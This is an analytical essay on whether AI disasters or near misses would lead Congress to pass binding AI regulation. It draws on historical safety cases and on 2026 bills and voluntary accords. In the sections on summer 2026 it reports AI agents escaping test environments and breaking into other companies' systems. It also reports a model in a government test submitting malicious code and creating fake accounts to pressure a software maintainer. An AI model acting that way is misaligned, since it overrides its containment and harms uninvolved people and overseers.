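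The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. An official who believes this will tell companies to update their software. The attacks also had no single date or place. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* had predicted both problems: people would get used to worsening attacks, and any anger would lead people to buy AI for defence.

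As of early December 2026, none of the three had led to a federal AI law. The theft and the cyberattacks are only weeks or months old, so it is early to judge their effect. But each time, people could blame a more familiar culprit, whether North Korea, the military or careless security staff. Attribution therefore looks like the weakest of the six premises for the harms that have occurred so far. It would be stronger if a commercial product killed Americans with no enemy involved.

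### How long Congress would have

Congress can move quickly when the cause of a disaster is obvious, as it did after September 11. If the cause is unclear, public concern fades before the investigation ends. Congress took about 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash to pass reforms, even though investigators had flight recorders and the victims' families were organised.

AI has already had one long period of attention that led to little. Policy groups saw ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as an opportunity, but two years later *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht 2024) judged that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 EA Forum post by the head of a think tank, says that Anthropic's Fable 5 model opened another brief window and that policymakers worried about the wrong risks during it.

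*Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, is more hopeful. Its author has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026, and doubts that anyone needs to die before politicians act. The essay argues that politicians have usually been able to wait for a disaster because their own lives weren't at stake. A single AI catastrophe could kill them too, so once they understand this they should treat it like a possible war. A commenter replied that people rarely change such beliefs through abstract reasoning and need something visceral, even if it is only a vivid scenario. So far the commenter seems closer to the truth, at least about Congress, which has heard the extinction argument many times and has not passed a law in response.

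Leicht also thinks the first big shock matters most, because afterwards parties have taken positions and drafted their laws. The history of air safety suggests otherwise, since the bill for a new aviation agency moved only after two more collisions followed the one over the Grand Canyon. Repeated accidents can renew attention if they are sudden and obviously alike, but people are more likely to get used to events that are frequent and hard to tell apart, as the autumn cyberattacks were.

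### The bills already written

This premise has strengthened the most since lc's 2022 post. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft framework for frontier models, and legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 AI bills this year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress could also copy the state laws. California has added two more, which set up independent organisations to assess frontier models and a public register of AI auditors (LaCasse 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

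*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), by Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a scheme designed for the aftermath of an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, say, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

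Suppose the developer claims that its model can't help a programmer with no security training break into a realistic computer network. If such a programmer does break in with the model's help, the developer must report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours, even if the intruder causes no damage. The agency can coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega borrowed these powers from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

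The scheme would cover many events that the state laws don't require developers to disclose, but it applies only to models that the public can already use. In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so the scheme would have to be extended to cover it.

This is a common problem with drafting a bill in advance, since the drafters have a particular disaster in mind and a different one may happen. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working out how to respond to an ambiguous event, the kind Elmore considers normal. People who want more than disclosure and testing are also less well prepared. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls for an immediate halt to frontier development, but a hurried committee could much more easily adopt a rule that companies already follow in California. Still,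 Congress wrote the 737 MAX reforms from scratch after the crashes, so the lack of a perfect draft is unlikely to stop a law.

### Whether opponents would give way

lc expects politicians to compete over who can condemn the technology companies most visibly, whatever they privately think of AI. The industry's opposition has also softened in public. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He also said that it wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to LaCasse. Few industries have asked for regulation in such terms before a disaster.

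People who call for AI regulation may still oppose particular bills. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib describes this pattern even among commentators with no commercial stake. They agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted rules against catastrophe are necessary, but they oppose each targeted bill that appears. A company has stronger reasons to do the same, and can sincerely support a federal standard while fighting over audits, penalties and what happens to state laws.

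A disaster also gives opponents of regulation new arguments. If a hostile government used AI in the attack, they can say that restraint would help the enemy, which strengthens the familiar objection about China. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 hacking campaign, it said that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. The argument that AI is needed for defence has some merit, but it applies equally after an attack of any size. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that it would fail once people had suffered so much disruption that they stopped believing AI could protect them.

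A law can pass without persuading its opponents. After September 11, public fear was enough to make opponents of federal airport screeners accept them. Nothing in 2026 has put comparable pressure on opponents of AI regulation. A disaster that killed many Americans probably would, but they might concede only that there should be a law and then try to control what it says.

### How a crisis law could misfire

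A government can respond forcefully to a disaster without publishing any rules. In August 2026 the White House shared details of a voluntary AI security framework with a handful of technology companies but didn't publish it. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates asked for its release and that the group Protect Democracy went to court to get it. After an attack, officials could also argue that publishing such details would help imitators. Even a binding measure can lack a published safety standard, as the June export order against Anthropic did.

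Even lc's hopeful scenario includes much of this. The post compares the likely reaction to the one after September 11, with bigger intelligence budgets, a new security bureaucracy and a war in the wrong country. A commenter added that the nuclear regulation lc admired had mostly exempted the military. Equivalent AI rules might stop the public from buying powerful chips while the leading laboratories continued their work under government protection.

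A shock can also speed up the technology's development. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and within a year Congress had created NASA and paid for a large expansion of science education. Those laws were prompt and effective, but they were meant to help the United States catch up. If Americans learned about a dangerous new AI ability because a rival had used it against them, many in Congress would want the United States to have a better version. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts this reaction from military officials in particular.

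Rules can also address the wrong cause. Leicht compares this danger to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. He thinks the first AI shock could easily be something like a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. Congress would then regulate deepfakes, believe it had dealt with AI and have little patience for the next proposal. After an AI failure in finance, people might not blame AI at all. Whitehead, an Oxford researcher quoted in IAPP's *AI risks are here*, expects such a failure to damage trust in banks and governments more than trust in AI.

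It isn't always obvious which cause is the wrong one, though. If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of the autumn cyberattacks, a law requiring hospitals and water companies to take those precautions would be sensible, but it would do nothing about how developers test their models.

Laws passed after a disaster may also be hasty. Toner told an audience in June 2024 that Congress was "not super good at passing laws, unless there's a massive crisis", according to *Helen Toner worries 'not super functional' Congress will flub AI policy* (2024). She expected something to go wrong with AI eventually, and asked whether "knee-jerk" laws passed in response would be any good. One of lc's commenters feared more specifically that Congress would accidentally ban useful safety research.

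Two and a half years later, she looks right about Congress's inertia. Things have gone wrong with AI, and Congress has passed no frontier law, hasty or otherwise. The fastest federal action was the export order, which the executive branch issued without Congress. The danger of a badly drafted crisis law has probably fallen since she spoke, because a committee in a hurry can now borrow from the state laws and a long federal draft. Some danger remains because members may still turn to whichever bill is most readily available.

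LawAI, a legal research institute, favours a partial remedy it calls radical optionality. The government would build expert institutions and pass the necessary legal powers in advance, but avoid heavy rules until the evidence justified them. An agency could then respond to a disaster as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after Fukushima. But Congress would have to create that agency without a crisis, which it finds hard to do.

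### The most and least favourable disasters

An event that satisfied all six premises might look like this. One large American developer sells an agent that answers emergency calls in dozens of cities. One afternoon in spring 2027, after an update, the agent stops sending ambulances, and 300 people die. The same model fails in factories and hospitals within the hour, so nobody can treat the failure as a problem only with ambulances. No hackers or foreign governments are involved. The logs are intact, and within days they show that the developer had found the fault in its own tests and that managers released the update anyway.

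The families organise, and reporters have names, recordings and a company to question. Congress has most of its two-year term left, and a large spending bill is due in the autumn. A draft bill already exists that would require outside testing before release and address what went wrong. Other developers support it because they want to distinguish themselves from the one that failed. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, but opponents would have little to say against it in public.

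The other extreme is a pandemic that begins abroad, caused by a pathogen that a small group designed using several open models. Millions of people die over two years. Scientists argue about the pathogen's origin for even longer. Intelligence agencies eventually suspect AI, but their confidence is moderate and their evidence is classified. Meanwhile, AI has helped to design the vaccine. Congress spends heavily on laboratories and disease surveillance, and much of the money goes to AI. By then nobody is still waiting for a rule on model testing, and no American developer is clearly to blame.

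According to Leicht, safety advocates asked for plausible near-term catastrophes usually name engineered pandemics and cybercrime. Both resemble the pandemic much more than they resemble the ambulances.

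## Near misses, and when they have changed the law

Getting a law after a near miss would be much better than getting one after a disaster, because people would learn about the hazard before it killed anyone. Near misses have occasionally led to laws, but more often a regulator has tightened its own rules, or the people in charge have recorded the event and carried on as before.

Dillon's *Close encounters* counts an escape from harm as a near miss only if chance made the difference. By that standard, two planes that miss each other because one pilot happened to look up have had a near miss. If a collision alarm sounds in time and the pilot turns away as trained, it was mostly the safety system that prevented the collision. Luck and safeguards often both contribute, so people can argue about which mattered more.

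A near miss is an event that could have done much more harm than it did. A forklift running over a worker's foot is only a small accident, because it does about as much harm as it was ever likely to do. If the forklift also hits a tank of poison gas and the tank happens to hold, that is a near miss. A failed test reveals a hazard inside a setting built to contain it, such as when a car crumples in a crash laboratory. An AI agent that gets out of its test environment and enters another company's computers has gone beyond a failed test, even if it does no damage there. A prediction has no event behind it, so it is easier to dispute. A dam's owner can dispute an engineer's calculation that the dam will fail, even a correct one, more easily than water coming over the top.

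### Why a narrow escape can make people bolder

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In one experiment, business students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors judged a fictional manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. One group read that the mission went well. Another read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. A third read that the spacecraft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss, although the manager had made the same decisions each time.

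In the second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley put students in charge of a simulated Mars rover and paid them according to how well they did. A severe storm was almost certain, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of crippling the rover's wheels. Everyone got the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about how the rover had come through earlier storms. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

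The students with the extra paragraph still accepted the 40% figure but were more comfortable with it. Sensible learning may explain at most some of this, since anyone who doubted the figure should have lowered it after hearing that the rover survived. Dillon and Tinsley call this a difference in felt risk rather than calculated risk, which suggests that a committee could hear accurate statistics about a hazard and still relax.

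Later work found that the effect depends on how people interpret their escape. Suppose a hurricane leaves a family's house untouched. The family may conclude that the house can withstand hurricanes, and Dillon calls this a resilient near miss. If a tree has crushed their empty car, they are more likely to think about who could have been sitting in it, and Dillon calls this a vulnerable near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment about a hurricane threat. People who had read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read about none. Reading about a near miss with visible damage removed this effect. The harmless version had made people more optimistic in general, which explained part of the difference.

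These findings come mostly from decisions about hypothetical storms, and behaviour in real storms fits them less neatly. Dillon cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people had evacuated. The needless evacuation played only a minor role in whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that year. Dillon also says that researchers still need to study how groups respond when some members have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. Congress is one such group, and it has lobbyists on both sides.

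After a near miss, a company will want to say that its safeguards held, while campaigners will want to say that everyone was lucky. Dillon's work suggests that the choice between these accounts can matter as much as the facts about the hazard.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The agency assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined. At the time, the law let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, while Merrell complained to her superiors.

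In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and its manufacturer stopped selling it there. The following March, Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the United States. The cases from American supplies occurred because Merrell had given more than a thousand doctors about 2.5 million tablets to try on patients.

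Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee already had a drug bill. He had been investigating the industry since 1959, chiefly because he thought its prices were too high. In June 1962 opponents on the Judiciary Committee, with help from the Kennedy administration, removed much of what he wanted from it. Then his staff told a *Washington Post* reporter, Morton Mintz, about Kelsey. Mintz's article appeared on July 15, and the American press soon published pictures of European children with malformed limbs. The Senate passed a stronger bill without a dissenting vote in August, and President Kennedy signed the final version on October 10, 87 days after the article.

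The amendments ended automatic approval and made companies prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. They also required researchers to get consent from most patients in drug trials. Kefauver didn't get his measures on patents and prices. The requirement to prove effectiveness became the law's most important provision, but it would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Kelsey had held the drug back under the existing safety law. The new controls on trials were more relevant, because samples Merrell handed out had caused some of the American cases.

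Thalidomide was an unusually vulnerable near miss, in Dillon's sense. The harm it would have done to American babies was already visible in German and British ones. The United States also had a bill under discussion, a senator who knew how to use the opportunity, and a heroine. Without a matching disaster elsewhere, a near miss would have been much less likely to produce a statute in three months.

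### Browns Ferry and the slow work of a regulator

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. A draft pulled the flame into their foam seal. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Cables for the main safety systems and their backups ran close together, so the fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. Operators kept that reactor's fuel under water with pumps meant for other jobs. Nobody died, and the plant released no dangerous radiation.

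The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was two months old when a fire damaged cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975. It published guidance on fire protection in 1976 and spent the next few years negotiating plant by plant with owners, some of whom resisted particular changes. In November 1980 it adopted a binding rule. The rule required older plants to separate the two sets of cables for systems needed to shut down a reactor, by distance or by fire-resistant barriers, so that one fire couldn't destroy both. Utilities sued and lost in 1982, though the commission granted hundreds of exemptions.

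Congress held a hearing on the fire but, as after Fukushima, had no need to pass a law. Unlike most near misses, the fire left physical evidence, burnt cables that engineers could inspect. It disproved the assumption in the plant's design that the backup would survive whatever disabled the main system, and nobody could plausibly say that the safeguards had worked. Even so, the binding rule took more than five and a half years.

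### The warning that reached only one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a Virginia mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, which they took to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The controller had not meant that, and the ground ahead was nearly that high.

Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the mistake through an internal programme that encouraged pilots to do so, and United warned its other pilots. TWA's pilots never heard about it because United had no way to pass the warning to a competitor.

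The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted only after 92 people had died, and it did so without a new statute. It clarified when pilots may descend, and in 1975 it started a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in April 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

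The AI Incident Database copies the idea of learning from shared records, and it accepts events that nearly caused harm. But it has no equivalent of NASA's confidential reports or of official crash investigators. Richards and colleagues found that since its editors began collecting responses to incidents, only 5.8% of new incidents had any response.

### Thousands of close calls near Reagan airport

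A reporting system can also collect many warnings that nobody acts on. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had found 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial flights in and out. In 85 of these encounters, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

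A different tracking system recorded 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, including 348 within 500 feet, according to NTSB chair Homendy's (2026) testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, points out that nobody had agreed on how near was too near. Pilots and controllers also filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls at the airport, and some described the problems that later contributed to the crash. The Army's own safety records showed no near misses.

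The helicopter route ran along the Potomac River, beneath the path of planes landing on one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the maximum permitted height over the east bank would be only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach. FAA rules required an annual review of such routes, but Homendy found no evidence that the agency had reviewed this one. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns and proposed changes, but the FAA did not act on them.

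This looks a lot like the rover experiment. On each busy evening, helicopter pilots said they could see the airliner and would stay clear of it, and they did. Homendy testified that such repeated success makes it harder for a controller to notice when something is going wrong. The tower's conflict alarm sounded so often that it could be heard behind 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half hour before the crash. Earlier research had estimated that 81% to 87% of such alarms were a nuisance. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen distinguish harrowing escapes, which leave people looking for lessons, from small failures that people barely notice. The encounters over the Potomac were close enough to be harrowing, but they happened often enough that people came to barely notice them.

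Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators search the records of the airport where the collision happened and not those of the many airports without one. But the FAA was supposed to check the route every year, and doing so didn't require perfect foresight. Homendy told reporters the agency could have used the data "any time", according to FlightGlobal. The FAA also didn't need a new law to act, since it restricted helicopters immediately after the crash and removed that section of the route from its charts within seven weeks.

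Congress has moved more slowly. The main bill, the ROTOR Act, would require aircraft to carry equipment called ADS-B In, which shows pilots where other planes are. In the NTSB's simulation, the equipment would have given the jet's crew 59 seconds of warning before the collision, instead of the roughly 20 they got. The board had recommended such equipment since 2008, but the FAA declined to add requirements as recently as November 2024.

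The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025, according to Reuters' *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support* (2026). House leaders then brought it up under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Rose (2026) reported in *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* that the Pentagon withdrew its support a day before the vote. Airlines and the owners of private planes preferred a rival House bill, which covered more of the NTSB's recommendations but left the FAA to choose the technology through a long rulemaking. The victims' families wanted the Senate's firm requirement. On February 24, 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 for the ROTOR Act, according to Funk (2026) in *Bill on NTSB-recommended aircraft locator systems fails in the House*. The bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed.

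The House later passed its own bill, and in July the NTSB was still pressing the two chambers to reconcile their bills, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026). Negotiators announced a compromise on December 7, 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In. The compromise isn't law yet, but congressional leaders expect to put it in a year-end package, probably the bill that funds the government, according to *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (ABC News, 2026).

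The compromise would also stop military aircraft from turning off their location broadcasts on routine flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The helicopter had not been broadcasting, but the NTSB concluded that this didn't contribute to the crash, because radar was tracking it. The change is still useful, since ADS-B In works best when every aircraft broadcasts.

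Despite thousands of near misses, there was no bill of this kind until 67 people had died. A detailed investigation and persistent pressure from families also helped produce the bill, which may pass after almost two years.

### A refinery explosion and a voluntary agreement

On February 18, 2015, an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, slightly injured four workers. It also threw a piece of equipment weighing about 40 tons, which narrowly missed a tank containing tens of thousands of pounds of modified hydrofluoric acid, used to make high-octane petrol. If the tank had broken, a toxic cloud could have spread into a densely populated area. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but can't issue rules, treated the event as a serious near miss.

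Residents organised and asked the regional air quality agency to ban the acid. The agency had the power to write a rule and began work on one in 2017. The rule would have covered the Torrance refinery and a nearby Valero refinery, the only two in California that used the acid. The owners said replacing the acid would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that their additive made it much less likely to form a cloud. Refinery workers and building unions feared job losses. Opponents of the acid replied that the companies had never shown that the additive would work in a large release.

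In June 2019 an explosion at a refinery in Philadelphia released about 5,000 pounds of hydrofluoric acid, again without killing anyone. Even so, the California agency dropped its proposed rule that September and accepted the two refineries' voluntary promises to install more safety equipment, such as extra water sprays and barriers.

The extra equipment probably reduced the danger, but the residents had wanted the acid gone and instead got a commitment from the companies that used it. Torrance had much of what the earlier cases suggest a near miss needs to change the law, including an organised public, an official investigation, a regulator with legal power and a second event. But giving up the acid meant a large and certain loss for two companies and their employees, while the danger was a cloud that had never formed. The federal chemical safety rule of 2024 required refineries that use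 the acid to study safer alternatives, but that requirement is among those now facing repeal for existing plants.

### Three Mile Island, a near miss that felt like a disaster

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators misjudged the reactor as having too much water because of misleading instrument readings, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The steel vessel around it held, and the two million people in the area received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives.

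The accident at Three Mile Island was a near miss in terms of physical harm to the public, but it had much of the political force of a crisis. For several days officials gave conflicting accounts, and some feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor would explode. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. The accident also destroyed a new reactor, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Most near misses are over before anyone outside the organisation hears of them, but the whole country learned about this one at once and didn't know for days whether it would end in a catastrophe.

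One of those had happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote memos urging the company to give its customers clearer instructions, but it hadn't done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island. The two near misses exposed almost the same hazard, but the NRC rewrote its requirements only after Three Mile Island, which had drawn far more public attention.

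President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the most serious health effect had been mental stress, and that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment. It harshly criticised the NRC for paying too much attention to formal compliance and too little to how operators would cope with an ordinary fault that got out of hand. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the agency's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power.

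The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and wrote a long list of requirements. Plants had to improve operator training and control-room instruments, and put an engineering adviser on every shift. They also needed emergency plans for people within about ten miles. Most of this was binding, and again none of it needed a new law.

The utilities also acted, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. The institute sends experts to inspect each plant and compares the plant's performance with that of others. It keeps its findings confidential and has no legal power to close a reactor. But executives see how their plants rank against their competitors', and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The institute has worked much better than most voluntary systems, probably because every owner believed that one more accident anywhere could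 shut them all down. Its inspectors could also refer an uncooperative owner to a regulator that had the power to close the owner's plants.

Opponents of nuclear power wanted Congress to go further, and the accident brought many new people into their movement. In November 1979 Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed a six-month moratorium on permits to build new reactors. The House rejected it 254 to 135. The following year Congress told the NRC to make emergency planning a condition of a plant's licence, a step the agency was already preparing.

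## The AI incidents of summer 2026 and the Senate bill that stalled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was the best known of the summer's containment failures. By September, senators from both parties were drafting a bill that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. Their talks had stalled by the end of the month, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

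This is the closest thing yet to a test of whether a near miss can bring about binding AI regulation. It isn't a clean test, because several AI researchers' public warnings about extinction also alarmed Congress, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the incidents.

### The containment failures and the harm they did

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. In a third case, a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had allowed internet access and had not enabled the model's safeguards against hacking. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no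 harm resulted. When it reran the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, attacks were no less frequent.

As far as the public knows, nobody was physically harmed in any of these near misses. A developer could say that testing is meant to uncover such behaviour, and a critic could reply that an agent with worse aims or a more fragile target would have done real damage.

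### A resignation and a draft bill

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that month. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

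Other current and former employees of the two companies spoke out in the same week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credits these warnings with reviving AI bills that members had already written. The July break-in seems to have had less effect on its own. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had cancelled a committee session on AI due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Congress may have needed insiders to explain why the incidents mattered.

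Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The group looked strong because Cruz could move a bill through committee and Thune could bring it to a vote. They could also build on an earlier bill by Thune and Klobuchar that a committee had approved in the previous Congress. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

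The senators published no text, but Reuters obtained the main terms from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, sets them out:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a **duty of care**, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could **block the release** of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
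- The law would **override state AI laws**.

The commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story published in the Deccan Chronicle.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help an amateur shut down a regional power grid, and plans to release it with weak safeguards. Under SB 53, California couldn't object if the company's own framework allowed those safeguards. Under the Senate draft, the federal government could have found them unreasonable and stopped the release. The draft was much stronger than the state laws on this point, although the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

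They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the lead Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks. She wanted stronger federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She posted her concerns on X on September 9. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) predicted a difficult path for the bill, which was still the AI bill most likely to pass that year.

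### Trump, Johnson and the case for self-policing

On September 14, President Trump, writing on social media, called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and claimed that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. In another post that day, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

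Some of that power exists. Federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize cases involving AI. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent to gain access without permission, so it applies much more clearly to a criminal who uses an AI agent than to a developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks into another company, as happened in the summer's incidents.

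House Speaker Mike Johnson made a more careful argument on September 15. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He argued that a company was free to slow down if it wanted to, but that a moratorium on AI development would end the United States' lead over China.

But the draft contained no such moratorium. It would have let the government block particular models and left the rest of the industry alone. Self-policing is also weakest where companies compete, because a developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't. A common rule would protect the careful company from that. Johnson's worry about China has more weight, because an American rule would not bind Chinese developers. How much the rule would slow American developers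 depends on how often the government would block a model, which nobody could know from a draft.

Some Republicans disagreed with the president. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, disputed the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first. Congress could then write some of them into law. Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" and called industry-led evaluations inadequate. It is the clearest evidence that the containment failures themselves influenced members of Congress.

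On September 16, twenty organisations, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. They argued that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and, contrary to the draft, a federal minimum that states could exceed.

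By then the House was about to leave for six weeks and would not return until after the November election. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a short bill requiring companies to be able to switch their AI off. He thought anything more ambitious was impossible before the election and unlikely even in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

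### September 29

On the last Tuesday of the month, Everett and Gold reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz told them, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). His objection shows that Cruz, who had been negotiating an AI law for weeks, would not let a different one through without a committee vote. It reveals very little about how many senators would have voted for Warner's bill.

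Meanwhile, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where he and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on what he now called "super intelligence". The companies promised internal safety controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it only made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

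The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) noted that the White House was reportedly considering whether to give it legal force. Making it binding on the whole industry would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

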